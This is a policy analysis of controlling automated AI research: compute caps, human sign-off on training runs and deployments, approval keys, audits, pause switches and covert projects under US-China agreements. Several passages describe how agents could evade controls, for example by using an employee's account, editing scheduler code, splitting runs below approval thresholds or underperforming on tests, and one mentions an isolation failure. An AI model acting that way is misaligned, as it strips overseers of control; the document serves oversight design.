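A cap on the compute a company uses for internal inference limits the total work its agents can do, however the company divides that work into sessions. AI Frontiers proposes only that inspectors monitor this compute, but a regulator could also cap it.

Larsen and Dean describe how a company could meter the compute its agents use. For each use of a model, the company would log the account responsible, the model, the chip type, the time, the number of tokens, the chip-hours and any research jobs the model launched. It would convert different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s. An independent auditor would check the totals, and the company would publish them, perhaps every two weeks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think companies probably already track compute closely to manage costs, so the main difficulty would be sorting it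 into categories.

Larsen and Dean's category of internal inference includes safety evaluations and the practice attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning, as well as the work of agents. A cap on all internal inference could lead a company to cut its safety tests to keep its research agents running. A cap meant to limit automated research should therefore apply to the agents doing it. Larsen and Dean also log AI monitors separately, which would let a regulator exempt them.

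Larsen and Dean concede that their basic scheme wouldn't stop a determined company from cheating, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. They worry most about companies using outside compute or mislabelling capabilities research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that companies can evade almost any restriction on research inputs by using chips that nobody effectively monitors. Run-time limits have the same weakness, because an agent on an unmonitored server can run for as long as the company likes.

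The ceiling limits the size of the automated workforce because every agent needs compute. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers if it devoted all of its inference compute to them. The table shows how many researchers smaller shares of that compute would support if the number of chips stayed fixed and efficiency tripled every year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use.

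| Share of inference compute for research agents | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 million | 12 million | 36 million |
| 1% | 200,000 | 600,000 | 1.8 million |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 |

These numbers are as uncertain as the estimate behind them, but a seemingly strict ceiling could still allow a workforce far larger than any company's human staff. To keep the workforce the same size, the regulator would have to cut the ceiling by two thirds every year. A ceiling in dollars would weaken even faster. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, partly because of better hardware.

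### Dividing compute between customers and research

A regulator could instead require companies to use most of their compute to serve customers. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027*, suggests 80% for customers and 20% for research and development. Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a July 80,000 Hours interview lists this among the steps he proposes taking now. Other members of the project have proposed different splits.

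| Proposal | Customers | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 80% | 20% |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | At least 70% | At least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities |
| Larsen and Dean's example of a company before restrictions | 19% | 64% for capabilities, 4% for other research |
| Larsen and Dean's example after restrictions | 51% | 19% for capabilities, 11% for other research |

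In Larsen and Dean's examples, the rest goes to safeguards, idle chips and, before restrictions, customer work that the company later trains on. Kokotajlo's 20% covers all research, so a company that spent it all on capabilities would have four times the capabilities compute allowed by the August proposal's 5%. Verification errors also matter more under the smaller allowance. If Larsen and Dean's 6% error means 6% of all compute, it is larger than the whole 5% allowance.

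A simple model roughly estimates how much such a cut would slow research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a company cut its research compute from 64% to 19% of its total compute and kept the same research labour, progress would slow by about 42%. If agents did all the research and their number fell in proportion to compute, progress would slow by about 70%. A compute cut therefore slows progress more when research is more automated, because it reduces the number of researchers as well as experiments.

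Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They call this estimate rough. They expect the delay to be too short on its own, so they would use the year to set up a longer-lasting policy.

Any percentage limit weakens if a company keeps buying chips. If its compute tripled, 20% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one. The AI Futures Project adds that most of the delay from a constant percentage limit comes while AI is still relatively weak. The project would prefer to slow down later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety research.

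Another option is to restrict which models may do research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, nine-month-old agents can handle tasks only about a sixth as long as the newest ones can. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider compute caps about as good as such delays or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has longer-term benefits.

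From April 2027, a California bill, SB 27, would cap the share of compute that very large developers use for frontier AI research, including running agents, and would delay the use of new models for that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

Using compute for safety research may reduce risk more than giving it to customers. In Gan's simulations, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, which was within one percentage point of the result for the best tested rule that also cut capabilities research. Gan has to assume how productive safety research will be, and the result depends on that assumption, but it is a reason to set a separate minimum for safety instead of dividing compute only between customers and research.

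### Costs and exemptions

Run-time limits would leave agents idle for much of the day unless reviewers worked day and night. If an agent could work for four hours between reviews, and people reviewed its work at 9 am, 1 pm and 5 pm, it would stop at 9 pm and sit idle for 12 hours until the next review. A company could add a night shift, but researchers who understand the work may not want to join one.

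Companies might instead let reviews become a formality. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that human approval can be perfunctory even where a company's rules require it. They also propose recording the kind of review each piece of AI work received and any defects found later. Inspectors could use these records to check whether reviewed work was as faulty as similar work that nobody had checked, which would mean the reviews were achieving little. An earlier warning sign would be thousands of approvals that each took less than a minute.

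Some safety research needs long runs. Researchers can't test whether an agent drifts from its instructions over two weeks if someone corrects it every four hours. For other safety work, the burden would be tolerable. Anthropic's agents spent 800 hours on their supervision experiments. A four-hour limit would have divided that work into at least 200 sessions, and a ten-minute review of each would have taken about 33 hours of staff time.

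Regulators could exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but they would then have to decide which projects qualify. The AI Futures Project would like similar exemptions in its own rule on older models, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

An exemption based on the agent's environment would be easier to check. Agents might be allowed to run longer if they had no internet access, couldn't change production code and couldn't start jobs outside a small allotment of chips. Inspectors can test those restrictions without knowing what the research is for. But isolation can fail, as it did in the July incident, and an isolated agent can still invent a better training method. So the company should have to keep the agent's code, data and findings inside the isolated environment until a person has reviewed them.

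## Keeping training and deployment decisions with people

Reviewers can't follow everything agents do, but a few decisions matter much more than the rest. AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors prevent AI systems from taking high-stakes actions, such as starting training runs and authorising deployments. Agents could still propose and prepare these steps, but a person would have to make the decision.

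Training and deployment matter because the feedback loop passes through them. Agents can come up with many ideas for a better model, but most of those ideas won't make the automated workforce more capable until someone trains a model with them and deploys it. Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as an extremely rapid series of decisions to train and deploy more capable systems. If people make those decisions, they can stop the process between generations of models.

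### Which actions belong on the list

Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies list what their AI systems may do and how much human approval each action needs. Their examples include modifying production code and accessing sensitive systems. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the US government might run a single national project to build human-level AI, and proposes checkpoints before initial training, post-training, internal use and each new permission. The table combines these ideas with other steps through which agents could affect their successors.

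| Action | Why a person should decide | Where to draw the line |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | It can produce the next generation of automated researchers | Chip-hours, counted across linked jobs |
| Changing the training data | A flaw can pass into every later model | One fixed version of the data for each large run |
| Changing evaluation settings | An easier test can make an unsafe model look safe | Any test that decides whether a model may proceed |
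| Widening internal deployment | It puts a more capable system to work on its successor | A new model, new agent software, a new use or many more copies |
| Releasing a model | The company may be unable to undo the effects | Every new model |
| Granting permissions | An agent with more access can do more harm | Internet access, passwords, production code or extra chips |
| Changing the monitoring or approval system | An agent could remove the need to ask | Every change |

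The list of decisions that need human approval has to leave out most of the work, because people asked to approve every small experiment would soon do so without checking. Approval also takes time, which matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose software quality would otherwise double every two weeks, as it does late in Chan and colleagues' example, and each doubling requires one new model. If people took three days to approve the model's training and three more to approve its internal use, each doubling would take 20 days instead of 14. Companies would then have a strong reason to speed up approvals.

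### From a red line to a definition

The principle dates from March 2024, when scientists from China and the West met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed that AI systems should need "explicit human approval and assistance" to copy or improve themselves. The rule also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability, so an agent can't avoid it by building a successor instead of improving itself.

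Requiring human assistance is stricter than requiring human approval. Someone who signs off a training run that agents designed, coded and tested has approved it but has hardly assisted. Anthropic says Claude "leads" a piece of work if it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. This is the lightly supervised category that had reached 26% by August. Whether such work crosses the red line depends on how much help counts as assistance. IDAIS didn't specify that, or whether people must approve each change, each project or each model.

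Clymer and colleagues held their 2025 workshop partly to fill this gap. They acknowledged that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear", but the participants broadly agreed on two thresholds and on safeguards that developers should have in place before reaching each one.

A company reaches the first threshold when it would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its researchers and software engineers. By then, it should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems, and have tools to detect agents that misuse large amounts of compute.

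At the second threshold, agents could rapidly improve AI, for example within a year, until it was capable of catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues define catastrophe as disrupting key government institutions or killing tens of millions of people. The agents would need only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills and less than 100 times the compute used to train frontier models at the time. Before this threshold, companies should be ready to tell their home governments quickly about new catastrophic risks. They should also be secure enough to stop outsiders, employees or the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software.

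Some companies may already have reached the first threshold. If agents more than double a company's output, giving them up would reduce output more than losing half the staff would. Anthropic's March staff poll and Kwa's models both suggest gains that large, but are uncertain. Clymer and colleagues expected most safety practices to take over two years to prepare, so a company that started when they published in April 2025 wouldn't be ready until after April 2027. They meant the thresholds to help people discuss the risks, not to trigger restrictions automatically.

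None of the four safeguards defines what counts as approval. The first comes closest, because it calls for developers to understand how their models are built as well as know the facts. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is "meaningless". To test for this understanding, they propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for important pieces of research.

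The audit resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. At least one of them must thoroughly understand each important aspect of the design, the code and the research process. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does, because researchers often don't know. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team fixes the problem.

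Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, auditors need to examine 90 for the same chance. Sampling can therefore reveal a general loss of understanding, but it could easily miss one badly understood training run. A company starts few very large runs, so auditors could examine all of them. The method is untested, and Bodkin and colleagues consider their grading rules immature.

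### What a real approval needs

A named person should make each decision, so that inspectors know whom to question. That person needs evidence they can understand, including raw results as well as a summary, and enough time to examine it. They also need to be able to refuse without damaging their career, which is difficult if their bonus depends on the launch date. Hastings-Woodhouse would put the burden of proof on the team that wants to proceed. The team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the next step is safe. The project would stop if the team had no convincing safety case.

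Inspectors then need a record of what the approver saw, how long they spent on it, what they asked and why they agreed, because a signature alone shows little. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects and found that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use in both early 2024 and mid-2026. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half. For changes with detected AI use, they fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate. Some of the fall may be harmless, because longer changes don't always need proportionally more comments. Still, the study shows how a company could maintain its approval rate while people paid less attention to each line.

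### Rules on paper and rules in software

A written policy can forbid agents to start training runs even though their accounts still allow it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that written permissions may not match actual practice, for instance because managers easily grant exceptions. It is safer to make the action impossible without a person's approval. An agent could submit a large job, but the scheduler would not start it without a digital signature made with a key that only a person holds.

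*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a similar design for business software, which separates an agent's ability to request an action from the authority to carry it out. If the person reviewing a request refuses it, the request ends. If nobody answers in time, the system cancels the request or keeps it on hold. A system that treated silence as consent would approve more requests without review when people were busy.

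An agent might get around this control by using the account of an employee who is already logged in, or by changing the scheduler's code if maintaining that code is part of its job. Inspectors could test for this by asking a cooperative team to have an agent try to start a harmless job above the limit without a key. They should also list everyone who can override the control, since emergency accounts often have more power than the written policy suggests.

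Too many approval requests would weaken human control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 commercial agent systems and found that most of those that ask for approval do so for single commands or calls. A few ask people to approve a whole plan. For a training run, it makes more sense for people to approve the plan and set limits on it, and for the agent to ask again only before exceeding those limits.

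### Why people approve bad advice

A key ensures that a person takes part in a decision, but not that they think it through. People often rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. They may follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem that the system didn't flag.

Medical experiments give some idea of how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

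| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In another experiment, residents (doctors in training) saw wrong risk estimates from a language model. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's care to follow the wrong estimate. An executive might similarly understand a worrying test result but still approve the training run because the AI recommended it.

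Other studies are more reassuring. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with only nine readers, false AI findings strongly influenced inexperienced readers but didn't change how often very experienced ones rated a scan as unremarkable. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors simply adopted the chatbot's assessments.

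It is hard to know how well these results apply to AI companies. Someone approving a training run has days to decide and can consult colleagues, which should help. But the work is harder to check than a scan, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. Asking the AI to explain itself doesn't reliably help, but *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that people over-rely on AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation.

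Another safeguard is to require two people to approve a decision, as the US military does for launching nuclear missiles. How much the second person adds depends on whether both make the same mistakes. The very experienced radiologists were wrong 54.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. If two approvers each had that error rate, judged independently, and could each refuse, both would miss the problem about 30% of the time. With the inexperienced readers' error rate, both would miss it 64% of the time. If the approvers read the same AI-written summary, they would probably make the same mistakes more often, so the second approval would add less.

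Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and require a supermajority of an expert board for decisions that may be irreversible, such as using a new model internally, but only a simple majority for decisions that are easier to undo. A board still has the same weakness if all its members rely on one document.

### One training run, from proposal to sign-off

Suppose an agent at a company with 100,000 chips proposes a post-training run on 20,000 of them for 30 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. The approval could work as follows:

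1. The agent submits the starting model, code, data, test settings, compute limit and expected gains. Software calculates a digital fingerprint of the files, which changes if anyone alters them.
2. The head of post-training writes down the main risks and the gains they expect before opening the agent's recommendation.
3. A second approver from another team reads a sample of the data and has staff repeat one of the small experiments behind the proposal.
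4. The approvers accept the plan, refuse it or return it with reasons.
5. If they accept, both sign with their own keys. The permission covers only the fingerprinted files and 14.4 million chip-hours, and expires after 35 days.
6. The finished model stays isolated until people make a separate decision about internal use.

Researchers have already tried something like the fourth step. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes an agent that planned to train a model on 10,000 to 30,000 examples before using reinforcement learning. A human reviewer told it to use the examples only to teach the answer format. The agent cut them to at most 3,000 and put most of its budget into reinforcement learning, and the reviewer approved the revision. The reviewer was trying to improve mathematics scores, but could have sent back an unsafe plan in the same way.

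The approval should also specify which settings may change during the run. *Interactive Training 2* (2026) presents software that lets people or AI controllers adjust a run within set limits and records every decision and its outcome. Its developers warn that such limits can't guarantee safe actions, and that high-stakes uses also need approval gates, budgets and a way to undo changes.

Afterwards, the inspector would compare the approval with what happened.

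| Question | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company run the approved plan? | Fingerprints of the code and data | The files don't match |
| Did the run stay within its limit? | Scheduler log and chip records | Extra chip-hours or linked jobs |
| Did the approvers examine the evidence? | Notes and file-access records | They signed after five minutes |
| Did they understand it? | An interview without AI help | They can't explain the data or the tests |
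| Could they refuse? | Their earlier decisions | Hundreds of approvals and no revisions |
| Did the model wait for its second approval? | Logs of internal use | Agents were already using it |

### When AI writes the whole case

This procedure is weaker if AI writes the proposal, the risk analysis and the summary. Suppose the proposal wrongly states that the training data contains no test questions. The risk analysis then concludes that the tests will be reliable, and the summary reports no serious concerns. The approver sees three documents that agree, but all three depend on one unchecked claim. The AI may also leave something out, as the models in Epoch AI's experiment did when they wrote up their results.

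An AI can influence the decision even if everything it says is true. If it offers a busy executive a choice of three training runs, the executive may never consider starting none of them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest asking staff, each time they make a major decision, whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. If the answer to all four is yes, inspectors should ask what the human approver contributed.

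Some researchers already depend on AI to understand their own work. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI's Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This suggests that companies can't assume the people who approve decisions have read the underlying material, though one person's account doesn't show how common such reliance is.

To make approvals more independent, people could write the risk analysis themselves, or have a different developer's model write it without seeing the proposal's conclusions. Approvers should also be able to question the staff who ran the experiments. The company could occasionally submit a fake request with a known flaw, such as test questions hidden in the training data, and record how often approvers catch it. This would measure how well approvers review requests more directly than counting signatures, though they might be more careful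 only because they expect such tests.

### Pausing and shutting down

People also need a way to reverse a decision once a run has started. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. The employee would contact a designated colleague, who would stop the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, so the model couldn't persuade them to refuse. The employee might have to justify the halt to risk and compliance teams within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

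Toyota uses a similar principle in its factories, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. But in an AI project, a spy or a disgruntled employee could stop runs repeatedly. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting junior staff only request a pause, but that might be too slow in an emergency.

False alarms should do little harm to training runs, because companies regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. In the example above, ten mistaken one-hour pauses would waste 200,000 chip-hours, or 1.4% of the run, plus the time needed to restart. Shutting down a model that hospitals or banks were using could do far more harm, so it should require stronger evidence or more senior approval. Frequent false alarms are also harmful because people tend to stop using a warning system that is often wrong.

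Pausing only selected jobs would avoid some of this harm. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with companies and data-centre operators to develop ways to pause specific AI research jobs. Customers could keep using existing models, and AI monitors could keep running. But stopping one job isn't enough if other agents can restart it. Staff would also have to block new jobs from the same project, revoke the agents' passwords and preserve the logs. Clymer and colleagues recommend preparing a plan to restrict agents after suspicious activity and shut them down if necessary.

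AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors check that kill switches can shut AI systems down quickly, and that the company being inspected practise using them at night and with key staff absent. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a US government system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, the system cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The State Department still runs drills that aim to deliver such messages in under ten minutes.

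Governments may also want the power to order a pause, since inspectors with read-only access can't stop anything themselves. A remote switch would be fast, but hackers could use it too. In Hastings-Woodhouse's national project, data centres would have no outside connection, so the president would have to give the order to the designated person on site. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed pause power could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. Requiring written reasons, automatic expiry and a quick appeal would make such favouritism harder.

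### Many small steps

Agents could also make a large advance through steps that are each too small to need approval. Suppose people must approve any training run above 1 million chip-hours. Fifteen runs of 960,000 chip-hours, each improving the model from the one before, would use the same 14.4 million chip-hours as the earlier example without anyone's approval. Agents may not even need training runs. If they made 24 changes to their software and each made them 3% more efficient, their efficiency would double.

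A limit on each action can't prevent this, so regulators would have to count all the actions since the last approval together. For training, they would add up the compute used on a model and all its predecessors back to the last version people approved. For other improvements, inspectors could compare the current agents with that approved version. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period.

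Companies already have some experience with cumulative triggers. As of 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests whenever effective compute, a measure that also counts better algorithms, had doubled. Anthropic's trigger was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. If agents made changes that each raised effective compute by 3%, they would reach OpenAI's trigger after 24 changes and Google DeepMind's after 61. These triggers called for tests and reports, but a regulator could use similar ones to require human approval.

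Comprehension audits could also help. Bodkin and colleagues define a contribution by its purpose and effect, so one audit can cover hundreds of small changes. But the combined effect of those changes may be hard to understand even if each one is easy, and the capability tests may miss that effect if the model deliberately underperforms.

A simpler rule would keep research agents on one approved version of the model and its software for, say, three months. The company would collect proposed improvements and decide on them all at once. People would have time to test the new version as a whole, and the rule wouldn't depend on measuring how much each change mattered. But it would delay safety fixes, and if the company could exempt urgent ones, agents or staff might describe other improvements as safety fixes.

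## Hidden projects, rival states and the costs of restriction

Inspectors can audit jobs, limit agents and check approvals only at companies and data centres they know about, so a covert project (AI development hidden from the inspectors) escapes these controls. It could also undo restrictions elsewhere, because a government that suspects its rival of running one has little reason to restrict its own companies.

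### Why covert projects are the hardest case

Scher considers three possible violators: an established AI company, academics with few resources, and a government with a secret data centre. The government is the hardest to catch, because it may be very good at keeping secrets and outsiders may not know that its project exists. Scher thinks AI research would also be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

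Until recently, AI research also needed scarce people. Barnett points out that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best ones without anyone noticing. Once AI systems can do the research, recruitment no longer gives a covert project away, because the project needs only a copy of a capable model, enough chips and a small staff to keep them running. The top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

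A ban would still discourage most people. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because researchers would fear prison and investors would withdraw, but calls the estimate speculative. The threat of prosecution would do little to stop a government running its own project.

Inspectors can realistically aim to keep covert projects too small to catch up quickly, but they can't expect to find every hidden cluster. About half of the innovations Barnett studied needed less hardware than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

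### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with research restrictions or make violations less likely. Only eight of them target covert projects.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations | Investigators need a first clue |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, signed statements | They miss organisations that nobody has declared |
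| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training code, monitoring inference | They miss hidden chips |
| Spread of dangerous technology | 3 | Protecting model files, algorithms and data | They delay a covert project but don't detect it |

Scher ranks the mechanisms in each group by informally weighing their advantages and disadvantages. For covert projects, Scher puts whistleblowers first, then intelligence gathering on organisations already considered high-risk, then the search for unknown ones. Governments could use all three now. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers asylum that extends to their families, since someone who exposes a state project may have to flee. Intelligence agencies could intercept messages and look for unusual chip rentals and hiring. Nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allowed such monitoring and forbade each side to interfere with it.

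Interviews, international search warrants and polygraphs are further down the list, though scientists haven't shown polygraphs to be reliable. In a sting operation, investigators would pretend to be running a covert project and see who agreed to join it or rent chips to it.

Whistleblowing is less likely to expose a covert project when the project needs fewer people. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 99.3%. If only 20 know, the chance is 9.5%, and a government would probably choose those 20 for their loyalty. Automated research reduces the number of people needed, so it makes whistleblowing, Scher's first choice, less effective and finding the chips more important.

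A covert project might also want to use large monitored clusters, because its own would be small. It could develop a method in secret and then try to use it to train a frontier model at a declared site. Reviewing the code of large training runs would prevent this, but it would not stop a project with enough hidden chips to do its own training.

### Three designs for an agreement

Under AI Frontiers' proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They would see much of what happened there, but might learn nothing about a military data centre that no company owned. Two other designs start with the chips.

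| | Whole-lab inspection | Draft agreement | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | AI Frontiers | Scher and colleagues | AI Futures Project |
| Main restriction | Limits on automated capabilities research | A ban on large training runs and on research towards superintelligence | A shared ceiling on AI capabilities, which rises over time |
| Main check | Inspectors inside companies | Chip tracking and inspectors at data centres | Chip tracking, audited data centres and open research |
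| Capabilities research | Inspectors look for it | Largely illegal | Mostly published |

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. The upper limit is low enough that it would have ruled out two models from 2025: DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which used about 5 × 10^24.

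Under the agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their theoretical speed, they take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore easily pass the lower threshold but not the upper one. A hundred such clusters working together could reach 10^24 in 18 days if dividing the work didn't slow them down. Better methods for training across scattered sites would weaken the rule, so the agreement also restricts research on them.

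The ban on capabilities research has a similar purpose. If the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling threefold a year, in about two years two chips could do the work that takes 16 today, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write it but isn't listed as an author, explains how the agreement would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that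 both could audit. They would then raise the limit on AI capabilities together, pause at the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and resume around 2040 if they had learned to make more capable systems safe.

Under Plan A, frontier developers would have to publish their model designs and training methods. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, this would speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and make the agreement easier to enforce. Developers would also profit less from new algorithms, since competitors could copy them. The AI Futures Project wants most progress to come from additional chips, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't recall a published algorithm.

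Critics in an online discussion with the AI Futures Project objected that open research could spread a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The project replied that restricting what researchers may tell one another would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It also argued that companies would invest less in algorithms they couldn't keep secret.

Publication would help honest outsiders find problems, but a covert project could use every published idea without revealing any of its own. Plan A is safer if important new methods need very large experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest some do. If they don't, the draft agreement is safer, provided governments can enforce its research ban.

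### What a hidden 1.5% could run

Alexander reports an estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario itself, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), each country becomes confident within a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Companies declare their purchases and sales, and analysts compare the two. They can't trace about 1% of sales, mostly because of smuggling and retired chips. Satellite images reveal half of these, and governments offer money and legal amnesty for the rest.

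The AI Futures Project assumes that the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. If 1.5% of these were hidden, they would be equivalent to 3 million H100s. Its model of a Chinese covert project uses only about 500,000, which is 1.5% of China's chips if China owns a sixth of the world's stock.

The table shows what each hidden stock could do at 40% of its theoretical speed. The last row assumes that one copy of a model needs 16 chips, serves one agent, and writes 50 tokens a second without stopping. It also uses Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day.

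| | 500,000 chips | 3 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | 83 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Eight-chip experiments at once | 62,500 | 375,000 |
| Researcher-days of work per day, with every chip running agents | 270,000 | 1.6 million |

These numbers are very rough, and the last row is probably too low because one copy of a model can serve many agents at once. But even the smaller stock could exceed the draft agreement's training limit many times a day, or run far more automated researchers than any company has employees.

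Alexander nevertheless reports that a hidden AI project would take "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive strategic advantage. This baffled one reader, because in the scenario's version without an agreement, superintelligence arrives about a year after the point at which Plan A would pause development. The reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially if everyone else was publishing their research.

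The AI Futures Project replied that the covert project would have far less compute. About half of the world's 200 million chips would otherwise be doing AI research and development, 200 times as many as the covert project has. By the formula Tadepalli took from Greenblatt, a project with the same labour and 1/200 of the compute would need about 11 years to make a year of progress.

The estimate is sensitive to the number of hidden chips, and falls to about five years with 3 million. Automated researchers also need chips to run, so a covert project would have fewer researchers and progress more slowly than the formula suggests, but free access to published research would speed it up. A decade is therefore plausible for a project with 500,000 chips, but it isn't a safe minimum. The AI Futures Project adds that intelligence agencies would very probably discover a project of that size before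 it succeeded.

### Inspectors now, or hardware first

AI Frontiers argues that human inspectors could enforce a slowdown today, but Alexander says the monitoring technology for Plan A's data centres would take one to two years to prepare. Barnett wants chip monitoring that can withstand attacks by governments, and says existing mechanisms need to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

Both designs that rely on chip tracking would start with human inspectors, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues want to add tamper-resistant devices later so that countries need fewer inspections and can use more of their chips for safe purposes. In the first year of Plan A, inspectors would visit data centres and all new training would stop, but companies could keep running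 existing models. During that year, technicians would install devices to confirm that nobody was training new models.

Inspectors can enforce a simple rule without new technology. Barnett suggests that if both sides distrust the available monitoring, each could, as a last resort, switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. But this would stop the chips from serving customers. A rule that permits medical models and customer service but forbids agents to design a new training algorithm would cost the economy much less but be far harder to verify.

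AI Frontiers is therefore right that governments could begin now. Its proposal is less convincing as a way to enforce detailed limits on a rival state, because human inspectors would have to rely on logs that the state could alter. Better hardware would help with that problem, but not with chips at an undeclared site. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors can't monitor chips they haven't located, and that the owner of a hidden chip could refuse to update its software.

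### Whether governments are running out of time

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Five are almost impossible to reverse, six are difficult, and four are reversible. A government can repair a faulty monitoring system or change its mind about admitting inspectors, but it can't make researchers forget an efficient algorithm or take back a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded.

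Even if a model was never released, a company that deleted it would have no reliable way to prove to a foreign government that no copy remained, because training produces many copies across many chips. The government would then want to monitor every cluster that could run the model, and a few chips might be enough to run it.

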